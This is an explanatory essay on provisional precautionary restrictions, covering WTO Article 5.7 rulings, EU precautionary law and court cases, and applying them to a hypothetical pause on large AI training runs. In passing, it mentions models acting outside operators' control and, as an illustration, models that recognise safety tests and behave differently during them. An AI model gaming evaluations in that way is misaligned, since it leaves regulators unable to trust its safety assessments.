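# Provisional restrictions on AI: research duties, periodic review and conditions for lifting them

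## What makes a precautionary restriction provisional

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government, or a company acting voluntarily, places on an activity before anyone has established that the activity is dangerous. Examples include a ban on imported fruit that might carry a pest and the pauses that AI companies put on parts of their own work in 2026. Such limits are based on the precautionary principle, which holds that authorities need not wait for proof when there are good grounds to fear serious harm and the science cannot yet settle the question. Authorities in the European Union can use the principle to stop the distribution of a product or order it off the market, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy.

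Unlike an ordinary safety rule, which is based on something people know, a precautionary restriction is based on the claims that there is some reason to think an activity is harmful and that nobody can yet tell how harmful it is. The second claim stops being true once researchers have done the missing work, and anyone who wants to keep the restriction then needs another reason for it.

That new reason depends on what the research found. If the danger is real, the restriction can stay as an ordinary safety rule backed by a risk assessment. If the danger is negligible, the restriction is no longer justified. If the research settles little, or nobody does any, the old reason still technically holds because the evidence is still missing, and a government could keep its restriction for decades by avoiding the research. This is why rules that permit precautionary restrictions tend to come with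 duties. From here on, a provisional measure means a restriction whose justification depends on the evidence still being incomplete, and which somebody must therefore review as evidence arrives.

Two texts have turned this reasoning into rules. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out guidelines that tie how long a measure lasts to the progress of the science. They are general guidance and do not change the EU treaties or legislation. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) is a treaty covering measures on food safety and animal and plant health. Members may not normally maintain such a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Where the evidence is insufficient (too limited in quantity or quality for an adequate risk assessment), Article 5.7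 lets them act provisionally, as long as they seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so a legislature that wants to restrict AI can use Article 5.7 as a model but is not bound by it.

### Stopping work and refusing licences

A pause is a temporary stop to specified AI work, such as training models above a set size. A licensing moratorium is a period in which an authority grants no new licences for an activity that needs one. The two can have different effects, because a moratorium on its own lets existing licence holders continue the activity.

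New York ran a licensing moratorium on one computing activity, "proof-of-work" cryptocurrency mining, from 2022 to 2024. Operators of these mines earn coins by having machines solve computational puzzles, which uses a lot of electricity. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021), which became law in November 2022, barred the state's environmental department for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that directly supplied such mines. A plant that already held a permit could keep operating, and could renew the permit if the renewal did not let the mine use more power. The moratorium therefore limited the industry's growth but did little about its existing size. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the danger comes mainly from new mining or from the mining already under way.

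### A date, a test, a decision

An exit condition is anything that ends or eases a restriction. It can be a date, a test or a decision. A sunset clause makes a restriction lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. A lifting criterion is a stated test that, once passed, ends or eases the restriction. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine the restriction at a set time or after a set event, and leaves the next step to their judgement.

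A ban's expiry date, the test for lifting it and the decision to lift it may not coincide. The drafters of a two-year ban may well expect the research to finish in the second year, the results to pass some test, and a minister then to let the ban lapse on schedule. But the ban can reach its expiry date before the results pass the test, or a minister can extend it even though they have passed.

New York's moratorium ended before the department had finished the study that the same statute required. The department had one year to publish a final study of mining's environmental effects, after 120 days of public comment and hearings in eight regions. The study was due on 22 November 2023, which would have given legislators a year with the results before the moratorium ended in November 2024. In October 2024 Earthjustice, an environmental law group that wanted the study, complained in *New York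 State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the department had still not completed it. The department published a draft in May 2025, and Earthjustice and 27 other groups called for it to be finalised as soon as possible (Reinvent Albany, 2025).

Even in the draft, emissions from mining remained uncertain. *Cryptic No More* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the department identified 11 mining operations with relevant public information but could not find out whether they used proof-of-work, since miners do not have to report their electricity demand. The department assumed that all 11 did and that they ran at full capacity, which gave an estimate of three million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The statute did not tie the moratorium's end date to any of this work. If the department had finished early, the moratorium would still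 have ended on the same day, whatever the results, unless the legislature passed another law.

In England, ministers lifted a restriction although the test for lifting it had not been met. In November 2019 the government halted fracking, the extraction of gas by forcing liquid into rock at high pressure, after the industry's regulator concluded that it could not rule out earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more. Imperial College London's *Why shale gas is not the right answer* recounts that the Conservative Party's manifesto that year set a rough condition for lifting the moratorium, pledging to keep it unless science could prove fracking safe. On 22 September 2022 the British Geological Survey published a review which found that the risk of earthquakes needed more study. The government lifted the moratorium the same day. According to DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022), it cited energy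 security at a time when Russia was cutting gas deliveries. In the Grantham Research Institute's *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium*, policy director Bob Ward objected that the review offered no conclusive evidence that fracking would not cause the kind of damaging earthquakes that had prompted the ban.

By the manifesto's test, the moratorium should have stayed. But the manifesto was a promise to voters, and it put no official under a legal duty to apply the test. Ministers also had a serious argument for lifting the moratorium. CBS News quoted the business department as wanting more sites drilled to gather better data. If only the restricted activity can produce the missing evidence, a strict test may be impossible to pass while the restriction lasts. A pause on training large AI models could have the same problem, since some facts about a model can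 be discovered only after it has been trained.

A restriction can have a working test for lifting it even though nobody reviews the rule that requires the test, as happened with a Japanese import ban. *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement* (Lang, 2008) describes how Japan banned apples, cherries, walnuts and other produce that might bring in the codling moth, a pest. An exporting country could have the ban lifted by proposing a quarantine treatment, typically fumigation with cold storage, that protected Japan as well as the ban did. It first tested the treatment on one representative variety, such as the Granny Smith apple. Passing opened the market to that variety only. Each further variety needed its own tests, and passing them did not change that requirement. The United States objected that no evidence showed variety to make any difference.

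A law that names a date, a test and a reviewer therefore still has to settle which of them prevails when they disagree.

### Provisional does not mean short

The United States argued to a WTO panel that Japan's testing requirement had been in place for 48 years and "could hardly be called 'provisional'". The panel ruled against Japan, but for failing in its duties to seek evidence and review the measure, and the WTO's Appellate Body agreed. The European Commission similarly reads Article 5.7 to mean that a measure is provisional because it depends on the development of scientific knowledge, regardless of how long it has been in force.

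The Commission mentions harms that appear only ten or twenty years after exposure. Direct evidence of such a suspected harm cannot arrive much sooner, so a precautionary restriction might reasonably last for most of that time and remain provisional throughout, if researchers are following the exposed population and someone reviews their results periodically. But the longer a restriction has been justified by missing evidence, the fairer it is to ask whether anyone has been looking for that evidence, which was the other half of the American complaint.

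A short restriction, on the other hand, may not be provisional at all. A six-month ban that gives no one a duty to examine the evidence is temporary, but it will end on the same day whatever anyone has learned, so neither its length nor its ending is related to the reason for adopting it. New York's moratorium was only partly provisional, because the legislature ordered the missing research but did not make the moratorium's end depend on the results.

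### The two errors

Exit conditions can keep a restriction that nobody needs or lift one that people still need. Every exit condition makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

A little arithmetic makes the trade clearer. Let p be the probability, on present evidence, that the activity is dangerous enough to warrant the restriction. Let K be the cost of keeping the restriction for another year if it is needless, and L the cost of lifting it if it is needed. Keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × K, and lifting it has an expected cost of p × L. Keeping is the better choice as long as

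p > K / (K + L).

If lifting a restriction wrongly would do as much harm as keeping it needlessly, it should be lifted once the danger is less likely than not. If lifting it wrongly would do 99 times as much harm, it should stay until, given the evidence, the probability of danger falls below one in a hundred. People who see the same test results and agree on that probability can therefore still disagree about whether to lift the restriction, because they judge the harm of each error differently.

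This formula is crude. K and L are guesses, often wild ones, and they need not be sums of money. The Commission wants the comparison of acting and not acting to include non-economic considerations, and it gives public health more weight than economic interests. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting. If good evidence is likely within the year, that is a further reason to keep the restriction, particularly where lifting it would be hard to undo, but this reason disappears if no one is doing the research.

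Still, it helps with the cases above. Russia's gas cuts did not change p, the chance that fracking would cause a damaging earthquake, but they raised K, the cost of leaving the gas in the ground. That is a reasonable kind of argument for lifting a restriction, though not the kind the manifesto had promised to rely on. A sunset clause like New York's ends a needless restriction even if repealing it is nobody's priority, but the restriction could also lapse while p is still high or unknown. A demanding test with no end date can leave a needless restriction in place indefinitely if the evidence never comes.

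The errors also differ in how visible they are. If officials lift a restriction too soon and harm follows, there are victims and probably an inquiry. If they keep one too long, the losses are products and research that never came to exist, and few people will trace these to a decision. Cautious officials will therefore probably lean towards keeping restrictions in place. But the firms under restriction know quite well what they are losing, and they will push for the restrictions to be lifted.

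### A pause without an exit

Suppose a country already requires a licence for very large training runs, and its legislature passes a statute that imposes two restrictions for one year. The first is a pause, which bars everyone, including developers who already hold a licence, from carrying out a training run that uses more than 10^27 operations. The second is a moratorium on new licences for such runs, which prevents more developers from becoming licence holders during that year.

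The figure refers to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach 10^27, while a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would take just under four months. The limit therefore applies only to developers with very large data centres, and does not restrict smaller training runs or the use of existing models.

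The legislature is imposing the restriction because the evidence is incomplete. Some researchers have grounds to suspect that models trained at this scale could do severe damage, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or acting outside their operators' control. Existing tests cannot establish how likely such damage is.

So far the statute has a scope and a reason but no exit provisions. The legislature has a one-year pause in mind, but it has not decided whether the pause lapses after a year or continues until someone lifts it. It also has not set a test that a developer could pass, assigned anyone to review the pause, or made anyone responsible for finding the evidence whose absence is the only reason for it.

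## The WTO's four conditions for acting on incomplete evidence

The WTO's rules on food safety and plant health deal with some of the gaps in this imaginary statute. Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement generally requires sufficient scientific evidence, "except as provided for in paragraph 7 of Article 5". The first sentence of Article 5.7 grants the right to act provisionally, and the second imposes the duties to research and review.

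The dispute over Japan's codling moth rules was the first to turn on these sentences. Japan lost before a panel, the tribunal that first hears a WTO case, and again before the Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law. The appeal ruling, the WTO Appellate Body's *Japan* (1999), divides Article 5.7 into four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The member adopts the measure on the basis of available pertinent information.
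3. The member seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The member reviews the measure accordingly, within a reasonable period of time.

Whether a member may adopt a measure depends on the state of the evidence and the information behind the measure. To keep the measure, the member must also carry out the research and the review. The word "accordingly" links these two duties, so a review held before anyone had gathered new information would probably not satisfy the article.

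A measure must meet all four conditions to fall under Article 5.7. If it fails any of them, the ordinary rules apply, and these require sufficient evidence and a risk assessment. A member whose evidence really is insufficient cannot meet those requirements, so its measure is unlawful. A government can therefore adopt a restriction lawfully and later lose the right to keep it by failing to seek more evidence or review the measure.

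### Insufficient evidence and uncertain science

Scientists can have plenty of evidence and still be uncertain. The WTO Appellate Body distinguished uncertainty from insufficient evidence in *Japan – Apples* (2003), a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. The Appellate Body's *United States* (2008), a ruling on beef from hormone-treated cattle, repeats this test and works out many of its implications.

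For a plant pest, a risk assessment has to evaluate how likely the pest is to enter the country, establish itself and spread, given the measures the country might apply. Showing that the pest could possibly arrive is not enough. Suppose two careful studies put the chance of an outbreak at 1% and 5% a year. The assessors are uncertain, but they can report the range and a minister can act on it. If nobody has studied whether the pest survives the local winter, they may have no defensible figure. Evidence is insufficient, rather than just uncertain, when assessors cannot give even a range for p, the probability of danger in the earlier formula.

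Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make the evidence insufficient. A member may base an ordinary risk assessment on a minority view if the view comes from a qualified and respected source. A government whose experts disagree can therefore often restrict an import without treating the measure as provisional. Article 5.7 applies when a respected view casts so much doubt on the link between the evidence and the conclusions that nobody can make a sufficiently objective assessment. I suspect many real disputes will fall near this line, because both situations begin with a respected scientist who dissents.

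If a legislature used Article 5.7 as the model for the pause on large training runs, disagreement among researchers over the chance of severe damage would not justify the pause by itself. The legislature would have to identify something that is needed to estimate the danger and that existing tests cannot measure.

A member must also have some evidence of a risk before it can act, even provisionally. The Appellate Body described Article 5.7 as a temporary "safety valve" for cases where there are signs of a risk but too few for a full assessment. The evidence must bear a rational and objective relationship to the measure, so evidence that a pest travels on cherries would not by itself support a ban on walnuts. In an emergency a member may act on limited information, and a tribunal will take the urgency into account when it judges the research and the review.

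### What Japan had to find out

Japan's import ban dated from 1950 and covered eight kinds of fruit and nut. Japan's agriculture ministry set out the tests for quarantine treatments in two model procedures it wrote in 1987. The United States challenged only the procedure for adding further varieties of a product.

Japan and the United States both had little scientific evidence for their positions. A few experiments had found that the dose needed to kill half the insects differed between varieties, but many others had found no difference. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's expert advisers, noted that whenever a difference appeared, a confirmatory test still showed that the treatment was effective enough. But he thought it was no more scientific to assume, as the United States did, that one treatment would work for every variety, including those that growers had yet to develop. He called this extrapolation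 "something along the order of intuition" and regretted that nobody had run a research programme. The panel was not convinced that a single test per product would give Japan the protection it wanted. The scientific question was still open when Japan lost the case.

Japan first argued that a member need only satisfy the first sentence of Article 5.7. The Appellate Body rejected this because Article 2.2 refers to Article 5.7 as a whole, and because the second sentence begins with "In such circumstances", which links it to the first. The panel could therefore examine the research and review requirements without deciding whether the evidence was insufficient.

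On research, Japan argued that it was gathering information through its experience of successful imports, and that the article obliges a member only to "seek" information, whatever the result. The Appellate Body agreed that Article 5.7 prescribes no method of collecting information and no particular result. But it held that the information must be germane to a more objective risk assessment, and that Japan's was not, because the panel had found that it did not address whether differences between varieties change how well a treatment works. Import records would not help much with that question. Each variety had passed its own tests before Japan admitted it, so a clean record could not show what would happen if Japan dropped those tests.

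Japan also argued that a reasonable period should be long enough for experience to accumulate, and should start only in January 1995, when the SPS Agreement came into force. The European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO, joined the case as a third party and argued that four years was not unreasonable. The Appellate Body held that the period depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to get and what kind of measure the member has imposed, and it set no fixed number of years.

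Japan failed that test because the panel had found that the information would be relatively easy to collect. The Appellate Body acknowledged that the duty to review had existed only since 1995, less than four years before the panel reported in October 1998, but it agreed with the panel that Japan had taken too long. It therefore did not need to rely on the 48 years of which the United States complained. By the same reasoning, a longer wait could be justified when the information is harder to collect.

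### Should neglected research end the restriction?

Lang thinks the Appellate Body attached the wrong consequence to Japan's failure. The Appellate Body treated research and review as conditions of the right to restrict, so a member that neglects them loses the right. Lang thinks a member has the right for as long as the evidence is insufficient, and that using it creates separate duties to research and review. A member that ignored those duties would still be in breach and face the usual sanctions, but the remedy would be to require the research, and the restriction would remain lawful.

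Lang's position is easiest to understand when the danger is serious. Suppose a country has good grounds to think that an imported plant carries a disease, but its ministry never funds the study that would show whether it does. There is no new evidence that the plant is safe, yet under the Appellate Body's rule the country has to let it in. Farmers bear the risk, though they had no say in the ministry's neglect. He calls this result "wrong in principle" and contrary to the wording of the article.

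The wording seems to allow either reading. The Appellate Body can point to Article 2.2, whose exemption refers to Article 5.7 as a whole, and Lang to the second sentence of Article 5.7, which imposes duties but does not expressly make the right conditional on meeting them.

The better defence of the Appellate Body's rule is practical. The country that imposes a restriction usually controls the research as well, while foreign exporters bear much of the cost of delay. If the restriction can stay in place without the research, the government has little reason to pay for a study that might force it to open the market. Sanctions for failing to do the research could give it a reason, but their size would be hard to set because nobody knows what the research would have found.

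The two positions may differ less in practice, because the panel recommended that Japan bring its measure into conformity with its obligations, which does not obviously rule out doing the research late. For an AI pause, the choice between them would matter more if the statute made the pause lapse automatically. Developers could then train the models that the legislature suspected of being dangerous because the research agency had done nothing.

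### When accepted evidence stops being enough

Article 5.7 is easiest to apply to a new danger that nobody has assessed. The dispute over hormone-treated beef raised the question of whether a government can invoke the article after experts have assessed the danger and found it acceptable.

The European Communities banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment, because the studies behind it showed a general risk of cancer but did not address residues in meat. The European Communities then commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it adopted a new directive that kept the ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, on the basis of a risk assessment, and banned the other five provisionally. The United States and Canada kept the trade retaliation they had imposed over the original ban, and the European Communities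 brought a case against them.

The provisional ban ran into difficulty because JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, had already assessed all five hormones, and international standards existed for four of them. The panel reasoned that JECFA must have had sufficient evidence to do its work. In the panel's view, the evidence could have become insufficient since then only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called the "fundamental precepts" of earlier knowledge into question.

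The argument over children shows how demanding this was. Children produce little oestradiol before puberty, and the methods behind JECFA's figures were not sensitive enough to measure it well. In 1994 Klein and colleagues published a method about 100 times as sensitive and found considerably lower levels. If children produce less of the hormone than JECFA assumed, the same residue in beef adds proportionally more to it, and the risk may be greater.

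The panel's experts disagreed about this. Dr Sippell called the new method a "quantum leap" and considered the existing data insufficient. Dr De Brabander would not call JECFA's data bad, but said nobody could know they were good without checking them by modern methods. Dr Boobis objected that scientists had not adequately validated the method. He accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than people had thought, though not as low as Klein had reported. The panel set the study aside because the method was unvalidated and the results concerned only oestradiol, not the five hormones under the provisional ban.

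The Appellate Body rejected the critical mass test. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to paradigm shifts, in which scientists abandon the basis of earlier knowledge. Sufficient evidence does not become insufficient because of small advances, or merely because more research is possible, since scientists can always do more. But requiring a paradigm shift would be "too inflexible". A member may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source makes it doubtful that the existing body of evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. The new evidence does not have to be good enough to support a fresh assessment.

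For example, suppose AI regulators have cleared training runs of a certain size because the resulting models pass a standard safety test. A respected laboratory then shows that some models can recognise the test and behave differently during it. This result removes much of the reason for trusting the regulators' original assessment, but it cannot support a new one because it does not show how dangerous the models are.

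JECFA's assessments still counted as evidence against the European Communities, but they did not settle whether the evidence was sufficient. A country that wants more protection than an international standard provides may need research beyond what was done for the standard. The Appellate Body added that the chosen level of protection must not determine in advance whether the evidence is sufficient. It also held that the panel should have explored whether the oestradiol findings from the study of children mattered for the other hormones. The European Communities had relied on children's low natural hormone levels when it concluded that it could set no safe intake for any of the six hormones.

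The United States and Canada had a reasonable case for a high threshold. Scientists had studied these hormones for decades, some of the standards were more than 20 years old, and the European Communities had itself argued in the first dispute that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment. If a single respected study can reopen the question, a government that dislikes an assessment may soon find a study that lets it do so. But under the critical mass test, a government could not have responded to the first serious sign that the old view was wrong until science had overturned that view. That comes close to requiring proof of danger, which precaution is supposed to make unnecessary. A government that reopens the question under Article 5.7 also takes on duties to research and review, so the article is a less attractive way to evade an unwelcome assessment.

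Lang, writing about the panel reports in this dispute, had argued that Article 5.7 should remain available after a risk assessment if policymakers discover flaws in the assessment, if new evidence appears, or if someone identifies a risk that the assessors had not considered. The appeal ruling covers new evidence. It probably also covers an unconsidered risk, and the United States conceded that a newly discovered pathway for a risk could make old evidence insufficient. It is less clear whether a member with no new evidence can rely on flaws it notices in an old assessment.

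The Appellate Body never decided whether the provisional ban met Article 5.7, because it found too many flaws in the panel's analysis and the facts were too contested for it to complete the analysis itself. So although the threshold for reopening an assessment has been stated, this dispute did not show which evidence would meet it.

### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

A later panel did apply all four conditions, to restrictions that Korea imposed on Japanese food after the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Korea demanded extra tests for radioactive substances in 2011. In 2012 it banned Alaska pollock from one prefecture and Pacific cod from five. In 2013, after news of leaks at the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the testing. The WTO Appellate Body's *Korea* (2019) summarises the panel's findings, which came out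 as follows:

| Korea's measure | Was the evidence insufficient? | Did the measure rest on available information? | Did Korea seek more information? | Did Korea review in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pollock and cod bans, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight-prefecture ban and further tests, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |

In 2011 regulators did not know how bad the accident was or which radioactive substances had escaped. Japan had acted without a risk assessment, and Korea's first measures closely followed Japan's. The panel considered that by 2012 the evidence was no longer insufficient, although much remained unknown. Korea pointed to the material still in the reactor, the possibility of new leaks and the contamination of seawater and sediment. The panel's experts replied that none of this was critical for assessing the danger of eating the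 food, because "the best way to know what is in food consumed is by testing it". A gap in knowledge therefore made the evidence insufficient only if the risk assessment depended on it.

Korea listed documents that it claimed to have used for the 2013 measures, including an international food standard, but the panel held that listing documents does not show that a measure is based on them. Korea also failed to meet the review condition because it never finished the review it announced in 2014. It kept up with the data meant for that review throughout, but the panel found no sign of specific government work on the review after September 2014 and no legitimate reason for suspending it.

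In April 2019 the Appellate Body declared all these findings "moot and of no legal effect". Japan had not accused Korea of breaching Article 5.7, and Korea had cited the article only as context for interpreting other provisions, not to excuse its measures. The panel had therefore exceeded its mandate by ruling on it. The Appellate Body did not say whether the panel had applied the four conditions correctly. The findings remain useful only as a worked example.

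The ruling also left open who must prove that the conditions hold. The panel had put the burden on Korea, and Korea had appealed that finding. In the hormone dispute, the European Communities had to identify the gaps in the evidence, but they were claiming to have corrected an earlier breach, so the same rule may not apply to a government defending a new restriction.

### When diligent research finds no answer

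A country could do everything that Japan failed to do, by asking the right question, paying for good studies and reviewing its restriction on schedule, and its scientists might still be unable to estimate the danger after ten years. None of these disputes settled whether the restriction could then stay. Japan had not sought the right information, the findings against Korea lost their effect, and the hormone appeal depended on whether the evidence was insufficient.

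In its 2008 ruling, the Appellate Body described insufficiency of evidence as "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one", which lasts until the member obtains the evidence needed for a more objective assessment. The state is therefore temporary but has no fixed time limit. The ruling also requires only best efforts, so a member need not guarantee results or predict them when it adopts the measure. Together with the rule that harder questions allow a longer reasonable period, this suggests that the country could keep its restriction for as long as it went on searching for evidence and reviewing the restriction in earnest.

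A tribunal could still check whether the country can identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it intends to take to fill them, as the Appellate Body expects of members. If the studies planned in the first year have failed by the fifth, repeating them for another five years would be hard to describe as best efforts. The country would need a new plan, or an explanation of why no better one exists.

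Research can also end the country's right to use Article 5.7 without settling the question. Ten years of studies may narrow the probability of danger to between 2% and 20%. That range is wide, but it may well be enough for a risk assessment, and the remaining problem would then be uncertainty rather than insufficient evidence. The country would have to justify its restriction under the ordinary rules, and it might succeed in keeping it, though no longer as a provisional measure. With the earlier 99-to-1 ratio of harms, the formula favours keeping the restriction when the probability of danger is above 1%, and the whole range is above that.

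If the range ran from 0.1% to 20%, the formula would give a different answer at each end. Further research might settle the matter, but the country might also settle it by deciding how much risk it is willing to accept, a decision the SPS Agreement leaves to each member. Article 5.7 sets no deadline for the country to stop waiting for better evidence and decide.

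## How EU law ties a measure's duration to the state of the science

The 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle deals more directly than the WTO rulings with the case of a country whose scientists still cannot estimate the danger after ten years. The European Commission wants measures to stay in place as long as the data "remain incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high to bear. The Commission sets no limit in years but accepts that new findings may require authorities to change or abolish a measure by a particular deadline.

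Both conditions have to hold for a restriction to stay in place. Scientists judge whether the data are complete, while the Communication calls the acceptable level of risk an "eminently political" matter. So a restriction can end because research has filled the gap, or because a government has decided that the risk to the public is acceptable, even if nobody has learned anything new. In the earlier example, the data are imprecise because they put the chance of danger anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, but a government willing to accept that range could lift its restriction immediately.

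The first condition is also broader than the WTO's. The Communication covers evidence that is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, but the Appellate Body held three years later that uncertainty alone does not bring a measure under Article 5.7. The two studies described earlier, which put the chance of an outbreak at 1% and 5%, might well count as inconclusive under the Communication but would probably be enough for a risk assessment under WTO law.

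### Research, monitoring and the burden of proof

The Communication expects research to continue for as long as the measure does. Where possible, scientists should report on the state of knowledge before authorities adopt a measure and, if necessary, list topics for further research. A later reviewer could use that list to check whether the research was done. Authorities should keep the measure under regular scientific monitoring and re-examine it in light of the research results and the measure's effects.

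Who must supply the evidence depends on whether the product needs approval before it goes on sale. The law presumes that drugs, pesticides and food additives are dangerous until businesses do the scientific work needed to show otherwise. The legislator may not authorise such a substance until the risk to human health can be evaluated with sufficient certainty, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". Where no approval system exists, users, consumer groups, citizens or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but the Commission wants to decide this case by case rather than make it a general rule.

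Under the imaginary AI statute, developers who want a licence for a large training run would have to supply the evidence themselves. But the pause applies to everyone, so there is no applicant, and nobody in particular has to supply evidence. The exception for tests would let a regulator allow a few supervised runs when only the restricted activity can produce the missing data, which was the problem with fracking.

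### Reconciling the Communication with Article 5.7

Article 5.7 and the Communication mostly govern different things. Article 5.7 requires a government to review a measure within a reasonable period, but that period does not limit how long the measure may last. The Communication ties the measure's duration to the progress of science.

The Commission reconciles the texts in a similar way, reading the reasonable period as the time needed to finish the scientific work and then evaluate the risk from the results. It adds that governments should not be able to justify excessive delay by citing budgetary constraints or political priorities. This is stricter than it looks, because a shortage of money is probably the most common reason research goes unfinished.

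Under this reading, a government would still have to look at the evidence periodically, even if a full risk assessment had to wait, because the Communication also calls for periodic review. Taken alone, the reading could allow the first review to be postponed for decades if the science is slow.

The texts are harder to reconcile when a government neglects the research. Under the Appellate Body's ruling against Japan, such a government loses its right to act under Article 5.7. The Communication repeats the four WTO conditions in an annex and accepts them for food safety and for animal and plant health, but its own guidelines set no penalty for neglecting research. They require research to continue and measures to stay in place while the data are incomplete. Outside the fields the SPS Agreement covers, a government could neglect the research and still rely on the guidelines to keep its measure.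 The Commission expressly allows for somewhat different principles in areas such as the environment.

### From guidance to binding law

The Communication is guidance, so a company could not sue a government merely for ignoring it. Two years later, the European Union turned much of it into law for food in Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the General Food Law. The regulation requires public authorities to follow the principle when they take measures on food, and it required existing food law to comply by 1 January 2007.

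Under Article 7, authorities must first assess the available information. If they identify a possible harm to health but "scientific uncertainty persists", they may adopt provisional measures pending the information needed for a more comprehensive risk assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires. Authorities must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the nature of the risk and the type of information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

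Article 7 takes the reasonable period from the WTO and, like the Communication, measures it partly by the state of the science. However, Article 5.7 obliges the government to seek the missing information, and the Communication says that research must continue, while Article 7 only describes the measure as "pending further scientific information", without requiring anybody to produce it. The regulation did set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which can commission studies, but this power is weaker than a duty to fill the gap behind a particular restriction. The EU still owes its trading partners a duty to seek the information, because it is also bound by the SPS Agreement, but a food company in Italy would find that duty harder to rely on.

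### What the Court requires before a temporary ban

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the Court of Justice considered a temporary ban under an older regulation on novel foods. The regulation allowed companies to sell foods derived from genetically modified (GM) crops after a simple notification if the foods were "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones. Dąbrowska recounts in *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* how Monsanto and others used this route for flour, oil and similar products from several lines of GM maize. Italy objected that the foods contained traces of modified protein, and suspended their sale in August 2000. A week earlier, Italy's national health institute had found that they did not appear to present any danger.

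The European Court of Justice held that a member state could impose such a ban without first challenging the notification procedure. But the state needs detailed grounds and cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk or unverified suppositions. The WTO similarly requires a member to have some evidence of a risk before it acts provisionally.

The review of Italy's ban went less well, stalling for political reasons after the scientific part was finished. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food took only weeks to examine the Italian material, and in September 2000 it found no specific scientific grounds for thinking that the foods endangered health. The Commission drafted a decision against the ban but never put it to a formal vote, because several governments distrusted the simplified procedure and the EU had in practice stopped approving GM products in 1998. The Commission had itself told governments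 in 2000 not to use political priorities as an excuse for delay.

Once experts have fully assessed a product, general uncertainty may no longer justify restricting it. In a ruling on the GM maize MON 810, the European Court of Justice (2017) held that neither the Commission nor a member state could ban its cultivation as an emergency measure on precautionary grounds alone. The law on GM food allows such measures only where a serious risk is evident. This test is stricter than the one the Appellate Body set in the hormone dispute for reopening an accepted assessment. A more specific rule can thus take precedence over the precautionary principle, and a law that provides for approving AI models after a safety assessment could likewise make those approvals hard to suspend.

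In *Gowan* (2010), the Court applied the principle to an approval system. The EU had approved fenarimol, a fungicide suspected of disrupting hormones, for only 18 months and for a limited range of crops. Its maker argued that the assessment had supported a wider approval. The Court upheld the limits, reasoning that when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm to health remains likely if the risk materialises, authorities may restrict a product as long as they do so objectively and without discrimination. A short approval reverses the usual default because the permission lapses unless somebody renews it, so the company loses its market if it delays producing evidence.

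### The duty to adapt the rules

The Court stated most clearly what must happen after a measure is adopted in a case about slaughtered cattle. In January 2002 a cow from a German company, Agrarproduktion Staebelow, tested positive for BSE, or mad cow disease. EU law required the cow's offspring and "cohort" to be destroyed. The cohort was the cattle that had been born in the same herd within a year of the infected cow, or reared with it in their first year, and that might have eaten the same feed. The local authority had 52 animals killed. Staebelow argued that this was disproportionate and that legislators must keep checking their measures against new science.

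The company relied on test results that weakened its case. In 2001, inspectors found BSE in 38 of about 2.6 million healthy slaughtered cattle and in 4 of the 8,952 animals killed in BSE culls. The rate among the culled animals was about 30 times as high that year and nearly 80 times as high in 2002. The company's expert saw no significant difference between the two groups. There were very few cases among the culled animals, but at the rate found in healthy slaughtered cattle, the expected number in 2001 would have been about 0.13.

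The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 12 January 2006* (2006) upheld the cull. It also set out a duty for the EU institutions to amend the rules when "new elements change the perception of a risk" or show that less restrictive measures can contain it. This duty falls on the Commission in particular because it has the power to propose legislation.

Under the second trigger, a restriction may have to be eased even though the danger has not changed, because someone has found a less burdensome way to control it. The BSE rules had already changed for that reason. They originally required the destruction of the whole herd, but in September 2000 a scientific committee advised that killing the cohort would achieve largely the same effect, and the Commission made the wider cull optional before the regulation began to apply. By the same reasoning, better security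 at AI laboratories could justify easing a pause on training without any new finding about how dangerous the models are.

The duty may be hard to enforce, because the Court judges a rule by the information available when the legislature adopted it and intervenes only if the rule was manifestly inappropriate. This protects officials from being judged in hindsight, but it could also keep an outdated rule in force. In *Staebelow*, however, the Court considered a later scientific opinion, from January 2002, to check that the cull was still justified when the authority ordered it. That opinion confirmed the earlier advice, so the Court did not have to decide what a farmer could obtain if the science had changed and the Commission had done nothing.

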